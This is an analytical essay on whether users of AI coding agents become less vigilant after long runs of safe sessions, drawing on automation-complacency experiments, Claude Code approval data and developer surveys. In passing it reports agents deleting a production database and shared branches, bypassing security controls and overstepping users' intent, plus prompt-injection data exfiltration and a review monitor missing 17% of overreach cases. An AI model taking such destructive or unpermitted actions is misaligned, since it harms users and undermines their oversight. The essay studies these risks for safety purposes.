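Some failures are also easier to notice than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, but nothing happens on the screen after a miss. Similarly, an AI agent's user soon finds out when an automated reviewer blocks a harmless command, but may see nothing unusual when it lets a dangerous one through.

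These experiments show that monitoring gets worse, but not that people monitored too little. Someone who glances less often at a reliable display has more time to fly the aircraft, and will miss more of the rare failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency in the strict sense, researchers would have to compare the attention each extra glance takes from flying with the harm a missed failure would do, and in a simulator a missed failure does no real harm.

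### Drivers over four weeks

Cars with partial automation offer a more realistic test. These systems steer within the lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) studied 29 people who borrowed a Volvo with one such system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks. Cameras recorded when drivers had both hands off the wheel or did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

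During the first two weeks, two groups of ten drivers were distracted for 6% and 7% of the time they used Pilot Assist, compared with 12% and 13% of the time they drove manually. In the next two weeks, the figures for Pilot Assist rose to 19% and 25%, above those for manual driving. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which also shows that new users may at first be more cautious with automation than without it.

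The third group, of nine drivers, didn't follow the pattern. They were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice as much as in manual driving, and this hardly changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that they relaxed sooner because they drove so much on roads where the system works well. Their training had also emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Volvo had also updated the software between groups.

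The clearest increases are based on little data. In the last two weeks, the first two groups combined used Pilot Assist for only 1.6 hours of the analysed driving, and the second group's 25% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes an earlier analysis in which drivers were more than twice as likely to appear disengaged by the end of a month with Pilot Assist. But that analysis used an earlier version of the first group's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

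Other evidence points the opposite way. Reagan and colleagues discuss a study by McDonnell and colleagues that tested drivers again after six weeks with partial automation. Using the system still took more mental effort than driving manually, although on an easy stretch of motorway it took less than it had at first.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. If Autopilot detects no turning force on the wheel, the car shows a silent reminder. If the driver doesn't respond, it adds sounds, and finally slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

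| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alert episodes that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

Drivers became better at avoiding a lockout while paying less attention to the road. In the episodes around silent reminders, the shares of time they spent looking off the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by 9 percentage points. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and found "windows of opportunity" between them.

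Both the reminders and the behaviour are imperfect measures of caution. About half of the silent reminders came when the driver had a hand on the wheel, because the sensors detect turning force rather than touch. The cameras recorded glances only in the seconds around alerts, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Still, drivers seem to have learned quickly from frequent consequences. An agent user might similarly learn which requests trigger a permission prompt without learning which ones are dangerous.

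### What one visible failure does

People can become more careful after a single failure, at least while they have to keep using the system. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The students could accept it straight away or first open the displays needed to check it. The experimenters told them the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses.

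At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students had seen it fail once at the start, and the other half had never seen it fail. The groups also differed in how many correct diagnoses the aid gave in between. Each of the four groups had 22 students, and the table shows how many accepted the wrong diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
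|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

An early failure reduced these errors by about three-quarters. It also lowered the students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its starting level. But students who had seen the early failure kept checking after their trust recovered. They opened 97% of the necessary displays, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. If people remembered only the last event or two, this extra caution should have disappeared well before the twentieth diagnosis. Researchers have also tried planting failures in training.

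In the table, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses and no failure accepted the wrong diagnosis less often than those who had seen five. The hypothesis predicts the opposite, though the difference is too small to show that longer experience helped. Checking didn't decline significantly over the session either. Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours is a short run compared with several hundred agent sessions, and these students had just spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. Still, the experiment shows that people don't inevitably check less with each success.

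Students sometimes opened a display without taking in what it showed. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the information they needed to recognize the error, but four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Records showing that agent users opened a proposed change before approving it could therefore overstate how carefully they checked.

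### When people can walk away

The students with the life-support system couldn't stop using the aid. People who can choose sometimes stop relying on an automated system that still outperforms them. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion and found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate.

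*Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports that researchers have replicated the pattern in many settings, but that it has limits. People sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks they see as objective, and they rely on an algorithm more if they can adjust its output. Early errors seem to reduce reliance more than later ones, so a developer may give up an agent that fails in the first week but keep one that fails in the same way after a year.

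Erlei and colleagues had 611 people predict how much water two fictional crops needed, or delegate the predictions to an AI system. People had a helpful rule for one crop and had to work out the other for themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated less on the easier one, even though its predictions there were as good as possible. But when it made errors on the easier crop, people delegated more on the harder one. Seeing an AI fail can therefore help people decide where to use it, and doesn't always make them avoid it.

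The experiment also compared small, constant errors with large, rare ones. There was moderate evidence that people delegated the harder predictions more readily when errors were small and constant. Erlei and colleagues attribute this mainly to people having less confidence in themselves in that condition, where nobody could make perfect predictions. The result therefore may not contradict the button experiments, where rare losses had too little influence.

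How people react to an error also depends on whether they can imagine a person making it. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is at least related to the question, while a recommendation for baby food is not. Trust fell 75% more among parents who saw the less understandable mistakes. Only 39% of them then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Few parents went on to use the chatbot, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second.

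People make a similar inference from success. In a laboratory experiment on school maths problems, Dreyfuss and Raux found that participants raised their opinion of ChatGPT most when it solved a problem that people find hard, and lowered it most when it failed to solve one that people find easy. But how hard people found a problem was unrelated to how well ChatGPT did on it.

This can lead people to trust an AI too much as well as too little. In another task, an AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. After making 60 choices and seeing the result of each, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters presented it as a "black box".

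By the same reasoning, a developer who sees an agent fix a difficult bug may trust it to clean up a folder. That task is simple for a person, but an agent can delete the wrong files. Even if the developer has never seen the agent fail, the agent may never have done this kind of task before.

### Reactions to a run of successes

A long run of successes could make people more careful, if they came to feel that a failure was due. Gamblers often reason this way about dice and roulette wheels. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots*, tested whether people reason this way about AI. They showed 900 people 24 records, each with eight outcomes that were successes or failures, and after each one asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some participants believed the records came from an AI predicting share prices, some from a human forecaster,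 and some from dice.

A better record raised people's expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. People strongly expected streaks to reverse with dice, but they reacted similarly to streaks by the AI and the human. So after months of safe sessions, agent users are probably more likely to see evidence of the agent's ability than to think a catastrophe is overdue. They would probably treat the same record from a colleague as stronger evidence.

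The experiment can't show how people react to a record with no failures, because every sequence included at least two. It also gives little support to the idea that people are especially unforgiving towards AI. Participants learned whether they had done well or badly, then chose between AI and human predictions for a final round. Good and bad results affected that choice in much the same way whether participants had been judging an AI or a human.

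### How avoidance stops learning

The hot stove effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. A user who gives up an agent after one failure can make the same mistake.

Suppose that an agent normally saves its user an hour per session, but that one session in 50 goes wrong and costs 20 hours of repairs. The average gain per session is

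0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58 hours

so the agent is worth using. Now suppose that people stop using it as soon as their own total falls below zero. Anyone whose first failure comes within 20 sessions will stop, because they have saved at most 19 hours and lost 20. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Of every 1,000 people who try the agent, about 332 give it up within 20 sessions. Someone who quits after a failure in session 5 leaves with an average loss of 3.2 hours per session. After another 100 sessions, they could have expected that average to become a gain of 0.4 hours, but they never run those sessions, so their opinion doesn't change.

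The other 668 have had no failures and think the agent saves a full hour every time. They are wrong too, but they will probably find out because they keep using it. Further use tends to correct excessive trust, whereas people who avoid the agent go on trusting it too little. But if failures are catastrophic, the failure that corrects a user's opinion may also ruin their business.

The example also shows why researchers should be careful comparing users with non-users. After 20 sessions, every remaining user has a clean record and every former user has had a failure. Current users would probably seem far less worried than former users, even if nobody underweighted rare failures. A study that recruits only current users would miss the people who became more cautious through experience.

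Avoidance can also be the right decision. If the failed session had wasted 100 hours, users would lose about an hour per session on average, and those who quit early would have been lucky. When avoidance is a mistake, users can escape the hot stove effect by watching a colleague's results or by trying the agent again on files they don't mind losing.

### What decides the direction

Whether caution rises or falls depends partly on the time between failures. In the life-support experiment, trust took about 20 good diagnoses to recover. If agent users' trust recovered after 20 safe sessions, someone running five a day would regain their old trust in four working days. Tang and colleagues found hard-to-reverse damage in 1 in 1,870 sessions, which for this user would mean one such failure about every year and a half on average. Even if recovery took ten times as long, they would feel confident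 for most of the time between failures. If the agent failed every 15 sessions, their trust would rarely recover completely.

This comparison is rough, because a lost database is much more memorable than a wrong diagnosis in a simulator, and the students kept checking after their distrust had faded. But it helps explain how someone can become more careful after every failure they see and still be careless most of the time.

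A failure can make a user more careful only if they notice it. If an agent silently corrupts a file, the user counts the session as another success and may check less in the next one, so their confidence could grow while the agent causes more damage. Misses, where automation fails to flag a problem, are the most likely to have this effect, since people in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues overlooked them more often than they overlooked false alarms.

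The severity of a mistake affects both how strongly people react and whether they continue. Users can undo a minor mistake and carry on, while a ruinous one may end the project and their use of the agent. An error that seems senseless could have a similar effect even if it does little harm, judging by the parents' reactions to the chatbot. But an agent's most dangerous command may look reasonable, so a user who narrowly avoids damage from it might hardly react.

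The last condition is whether people can stop using the system. A developer whose employer requires agents is in the same position as the students with the life-support aid, and is likely to respond to a failure by checking more. A freelancer can go back to writing code by hand. Many users can also withdraw only the permission that caused the trouble. They then learn nothing more about how the agent behaves with that permission, but they may not need to. If letting the agent delete storage volumes saves a few minutes a month, a user loses very little by never allowing it again.

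### Why small errors may not help

Coding agents make many small mistakes, such as breaking a test or editing the wrong function, and these might protect users against complacency. The flight simulations give this idea some support, because people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. A user who reads everything the agent does because of its small mistakes may also notice a catastrophic command.

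But the failures in those simulations were all of the same general kind, and an agent's small and large errors may differ in kind. Suppose two agents each make a minor mistake in one session out of ten, but one causes a catastrophe every 1,000 sessions on average and the other every 100,000. After 200 sessions, a user of either agent will have seen about 20 minor mistakes. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time is 82% with the first agent and 99.8% with the second. The minor mistakes don't help users tell the two agents apart, and seeing no catastrophe helps only slightly.

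Small mistakes are an unreliable guide to how often large ones will happen, because the ratio between them depends on what the agent can reach. In Tang and colleagues' data, there were about 124 easily reversed episodes for each one that was hard to reverse. But deleting the wrong folder is a minor mistake in a test copy and may be a disaster in a live system, so a user who gives an agent access to the live system can't assume that the old ratio still applies.

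Small mistakes can also mislead people about how bad a failure might be. At the rates in the same data, a user with 750 sessions would expect about 50 easily reversed episodes and would have about a 67% chance of never having seen one that was hard to reverse. Most such users would have fixed every mistake they had seen, and could wrongly conclude that the agent's failures, though frequent, are always easy to fix.

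These users would have adapted their checks to the failures they had met. Running the tests and skimming the changed code will catch a broken function, and each bug they find this way encourages them to check the same way again. Both checks could miss a command that deletes a storage volume, because the code may not change and the tests can still pass. The Autopilot drivers had a similar problem. They could learn the timing of the car's thousands of reminders to keep their hands on the wheel, but those reminders gave them no practice at spotting a hazard on the road.

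## What do records and surveys of agent users show?

Companies that run coding agents can see how their customers' habits change over months of real work. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as beginners. Underweighting rare catastrophic failures could explain this difference, but so could several other factors that don't involve carelessness.

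### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved everything in about 20% of their sessions. That share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In Anthropic's data, they interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, however, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

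The increase could come entirely from greater use of auto-approve, without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose that people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they auto-approve, however experienced they are. If auto-approved sessions go from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%.

To estimate the stakes, Anthropic had Claude grade a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, though Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

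The 0.8% is a share of actions, and a single session can include many. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four user prompts, each of which sets off around 10 actions. If 0.8% of those 40 actions were irreversible, there would be one about every three sessions. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different products. Most irreversible actions are what the user wanted, so the 0.8% indicates how often a mistake would be hard to undo rather than how often agents make mistakes.

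### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. Anthropic reported a higher approval rate, 97%, in August 2026, though the two figures may come from different kinds of users.

Neither figure is enough to show that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9% of prompts, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. At that rate, someone who approves 93% of prompts is refusing many safe ones, for reasons such as the agent choosing a clumsy approach. Refusals like these would hide the 0.1-point difference between the first two users.

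Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything the agent proposes. A careful user would also reject plans more often than single commands, because a plan for a whole task can be unsuitable in many more ways.

A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers working in a test environment, who didn't know what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

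This is the most direct evidence that people's caution fades as harmless prompts accumulate. But the decline happened within a single session, so it may reflect tiredness or habit more than anything learned from months of safe use. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest to click. The testers had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects.

Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. They can't have lost much caution by then, so most of the misses need another explanation. Evidence from a simulated day of supervising an agent, described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), supports this conclusion. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank records to help with a travel budget, went beyond the day's goals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,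 Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people explicitly approved most of these actions.

### Five explanations for rising auto-approval

The rise from 20% to over 40% has at least five possible explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Models got better | Auto-approval rises after each new release, among new and experienced users alike |
| Users changed the default | Each user switches once, when they learn about the setting or get tired of prompts |
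| Different people stayed | Individuals don't change, and the heaviest users auto-approved from the start |
| Users moved from approving to monitoring | Experienced users still catch dangerous actions, but by interrupting |
| Users became complacent | Experienced users catch fewer dangerous actions and don't make up for it with other precautions |

Better models probably account for some of the change. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February 2026 had switched to newer models along the way, so experience and model quality rose together. Anthropic notes that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew smoothly across model releases. This suggests that better models weren't the only cause, but the evidence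 is about the length of those stretches, not users' approval settings.

Users' skill may matter too. In the 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model rate how well each user understood the task. Prompts from experts set off about 12 actions on average, compared with five for novices. Some of the difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the month, the type of work and the model family. People who know what to ask for may have less reason to stop the agent after every step. But the ratings did not measure users' experience with agents.

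Default settings complicate the comparison with beginners. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so a beginner who approved every action by hand may never have considered doing anything else. The gradual rise is consistent with this explanation, because the average would rise smoothly even if each user switched only once, at a different time.

The users with the most sessions are also unusual. The study appeared five months after the earliest sign-ups it counted, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least seven every working day. The entire rise could come from differences in who reaches 750 sessions, even if no one changed their habits. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users auto-approve everything and 800 approve everything by hand. If 80 of the first group and 120 of the second reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers make up 20% of new users but 40% of those with 750 sessions.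 People who auto-approve may well be more likely to reach that number, because they can run several sessions at once without interruptions.

Some users' stated preferences fit the idea that users have moved to monitoring. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced agent users, of whom 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Monitoring can also catch a misunderstanding that approving individual commands would miss, since each command may look reasonable on its own.

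But users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work right. In Anthropic's records, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, compared with 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

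Monitoring also depends on users being able to see what the agent is doing and react in time. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use an agent on their own data. All ten checked its results, but eight had difficulty following its work as it ran. Even a user who follows every step may be too slow to interrupt a harmful command. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. Requiring approval avoids this problem because the command doesn't run until the user allows it.

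Approving fewer actions by hand is not enough to establish complacency, because users may still be taking adequate precautions. An experienced user may auto-approve because they work in a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach, or because they have good backups. Wu and colleagues looked for this kind of compensation. They found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy were more likely to approve the remaining requests without close review, and they found no sign that these developers used more safeguards. This fits complacency better than a careful shift from manual approval to other safeguards, but the study compared different developers at a single point in time.

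It is also unclear how much harm auto-approval causes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse discussed earlier partly to auto-approved actions. That is 28%, which is within the range for the share of Claude Code sessions that users auto-approve overall. The comparison doesn't show that auto-approval is especially dangerous, but it is also too rough to show that it is safe, because the reports cover several products and people choose which failures to report.

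The published averages don't show which of these explanations is correct, and several are probably true at once. A user might turn off approval prompts because the model has improved, watch the agent closely for a month, and then start answering email while it works. In Anthropic's figures, that user would look the same as one who kept watching.

### Failures people have lived through

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) directly compared people who had experienced a failure with people who hadn't. They used 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to identify 23 kinds of failure, from excessive flattery to bypassing security controls. They then recruited 73 people, most of whom used agents very frequently. Each person read short scenarios about five kinds of failure. For each kind, participants said whether they had experienced it and rated how serious it was, how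 easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again afterwards.

This produced 365 ratings, of which 187 came from people who had experienced that kind of failure, 114 from people who hadn't but thought it plausible, and 64 from people who hadn't and thought it implausible. On a five-point scale, people who thought a failure plausible but hadn't experienced it rated it 0.60 points more serious than people who had. They were also 0.87 points less willing to delegate again. These estimates adjust for differences between people and between the 23 kinds of failure, so they don't just reflect common kinds tending to be mild.

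Mittal and colleagues write that this pattern follows the description–experience gap. It is similar in that people who had only read about a failure took it more seriously than people who had lived through it. But the people in this study rated how bad the outcome was, which is the loss *L* in the formula for when a check is worthwhile. The classic experiments on the gap measured how much weight people gave to the probability *p* of a rare outcome whose size they knew.

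The comparison also differs from the one in the classic experiments, where much of the gap comes from people who have seen the rare event too seldom or not at all. The agent users who most resemble them, those who had never experienced the failure, were the more worried group. The hypothesis would instead predict that heavy users who have never experienced a failure are relaxed about it. But the more worried group had just read a vivid description of the failure, and people who call a failure serious don't necessarily check for it at work.

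People who had experienced a failure may also have seen a mild version of it. An agent that goes beyond its task might reformat a few files or delete a customer's records, and users who had seen either would report the same kind of failure. One participant had to discard all of the agent's changes and redo the fix by hand, but rated the failure only "slightly serious". Perhaps they had learned to dismiss real harm, or perhaps losing an hour's work isn't very serious.

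The hot stove effect could also have shaped the sample. The study recruited frequent agent users, so it would tend to miss anyone who gave up on agents after a disaster.

The study provides even less evidence about catastrophes. The two kinds of failure that people rated most serious were bypassing security controls, which 5 of 17 had experienced, and exposing information to people or tools that shouldn't have it, which 1 of 14 had. Together they account for only 6 of the 187 ratings based on experience. Users who have become relaxed about flattery and unfinished work may still fear data leaks as much as before.

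Across the 23 kinds of failure, seriousness and ease of noticing had a correlation of −0.61, so people tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. If they are right, a record with no failures is least reliable for the most serious kinds, and some of the 13 people who reported no exposure of information may have had information exposed without knowing it. But the correlation is based on people's expectations, not on measurements of what they notice.

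People who had experienced a failure also more often suggested changing the agent's instructions or checking its work by hand, while those who only imagined one more often suggested restricting its permissions. Better instructions may be enough to prevent everyday mistakes, but PocketOS's written safety rules didn't stop its agent from deleting the database, whereas a token with narrower permissions would have. If users base their precautions on frequent, mild failures, those precautions may not work against rare, severe ones.

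### How checking changes with experience

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 34% of the 107 said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 32% said they step back after an agent has performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

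Most of the respondents didn't report losing caution, although Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 34% is an underestimate because it is self-reported. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Around 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% would never grant an agent full administrator access. For these users, becoming less careful might mean skimming requests to read a file while still checking requests to delete one.

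Two studies followed the same people over time. In one, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), some developers said they had been much more cautious six months earlier, while others said they were spending more time checking whether code was correct and secure. These accounts don't show which change was more common.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined records of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.6% in the later half. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

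Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer with themselves over time, so the rise can't be due to cautious reviewers leaving. But agents were improving during those months, and reviewers may have learned which tasks to give them. Reviewers' comments were about as long, specific and varied at the end as at the beginning. That is some evidence against complacency, since less careful reading might have made comments shorter or vaguer, but a reviewer who approves code without reading it may leave no comment to measure. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from approving an action that could delete something.

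In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not reliably different. Even for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, 21% often approved without looking closely. A developer who is careful about catching bugs may therefore still approve a dangerous command.

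Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew about problems with agents were no more careful. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that incident reports keep users careful, but it doesn't show that the reports make them careless. Developers who review actions less closely may run into more problems, and people who tick more boxes in a survey would appear both better informed and less careful. The quality of the online answers is also a concern, since only 203 of 583 submissions passed the researchers' screening.

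Other surveys are evidence against a simple link between experience and carelessness. Of the 116 people surveyed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. But people with more years of experience read more carefully (a correlation of 0.27) and were less likely to accept code based on their confidence in it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts from researchers who write code and found that their ways of checking varied little with programming experience, but less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more.

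These surveys mostly measure programming experience, but the hypothesis is that using AI agents safely for a while lowers caution. Someone who has spent 20 years repairing broken software has seen many rare failures and knows what a bad command looks like, while someone who has run an agent safely for six months may not have seen any rare failures.

Chatbot use gives a hint about the second kind. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least sometimes. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers. Yet people who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people who weren't familiar with it at all.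 Chatbot mistakes are common enough that regular users see them, so familiarity can teach people to expect them. It may not teach them to expect an agent failure that happens once in thousands of sessions.

### A study that could separate the explanations

A more decisive study would plant dangerous commands among the permission prompts of users working on their own projects. A company could get users' consent in advance, show each person one dangerous command at a random point in their first 750 sessions, and block it even if they approved it. The share of people who refused the command would measure vigilance far better than an overall approval rate.

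Random timing would also keep dropout from biasing the comparison. Among the people who reached 750 sessions, some would have been tested in session 10 and others in session 750. If the later group caught fewer commands, it couldn't be because cautious people had left. The researchers would need about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 10%. If only one new user in five reached 750 sessions, they would have to enrol about 3,700.

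To separate the effect of experience from that of better models, researchers could test people in the same week who had started using the agent in different months. People who auto-approve don't see prompts, so researchers would have to show them a simulated command while the agent is working and see whether they interrupt it before it would have finished. Researchers would also need to record each person's backups and permissions, because someone who can restore everything in five minutes has less reason to be vigilant.

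A fall in vigilance could still be a sensible response to a long safe record. The researchers could therefore show newcomers a written summary of a similar record, such as 750 sessions without a catastrophic failure, and ask both them and the experienced users to estimate the chance of one. If the newcomers became just as relaxed as the experienced users, the record would explain the change, though it might not justify so much confidence. If experienced users caught fewer dangerous commands than newcomers who gave the same estimate, had the same protections and could recognise the danger equally well, that would be good evidence of underweighting.

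## Do the companies that build and deploy agents escape the problem?

A company could run such a study because it already has a record of every user's sessions. If a catastrophic failure occurs in 1 session in 10,000, most users won't have seen one, but a million sessions will contain about 100. Chance would rarely push that count below 80 or above 120, so a company that found every failure could place the rate between about 1 in 12,500 and 1 in 8,300. It would then be making something close to a decision from description, while its customers were still deciding from experience.

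Companies that only deploy agents are in between. Ten developers who each run five sessions a working day produce about 12,500 sessions a year. Their employer has a 71% chance of seeing at least one failure in that year if 1 session in 10,000 fails, and a 12% chance if 1 in 100,000 does.

### What weakens a pooled record

The count of 100 assumes that somebody notices and reports each failure. If people report only one in twenty, the company will count five failures and estimate a rate of 1 in 200,000. Searching the logs won't always find the rest. Anthropic writes that when hostile instructions in a web page or file trick an agent into sending data to an attacker, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The vendor with that log may not know what the data was worth, and the customer who knows the loss has few other sessions to compare it with.

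Even a company with heavy traffic may have few well-documented failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which agents deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a production database. To test the model that reviews actions in auto mode, Anthropic could easily collect 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, but it had only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping what the user wanted, because each case required an agent to attempt something dangerous and a person to catch and label it. The model let 17% of the 52 through, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

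A new model has no track record of its own. A vendor whose customers run a million sessions a week could build one in days, but about 100 customers would have suffered the failures it records. The older record may also come from agents that could do less damage. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

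The people who read a company's failure figures may still underweight them. A product manager may have a report of 100 failures but several hundred safe sessions of their own, and people often give experience more weight than descriptions. Managers also change jobs. One who stays for two years has about a two-thirds chance of leaving before a failure that happens once in five years on average, while the benefits of a faster release show up within weeks. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigation concluded that "NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety. Safety lost out" (quoted in BYU News, *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*).

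None of this shows that AI companies underweight rare failures. It does mean that owning the data isn't enough to prevent it.

### Near-misses that look like successes

Companies can learn from near-misses, which are more common than disasters. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. According to Tinsley, a management researcher, many and perhaps most man-made disasters follow near-misses that organisations could have learned from but often didn't.

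One reason is that people judge a decision by how it turned out. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They rated the manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one whose mission failed. If AI companies judge their staff in the same way, a team that releases an agent with a dangerous flaw that happens to cause no harm will look about as competent as a team that releases a safe one.

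In a second set of studies, people with information about near-misses chose a riskier option than people without it. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people had lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily doing so. This is close to the narrowest sense of underweighting, in which a person's estimate stays the same but has less influence on what they do.

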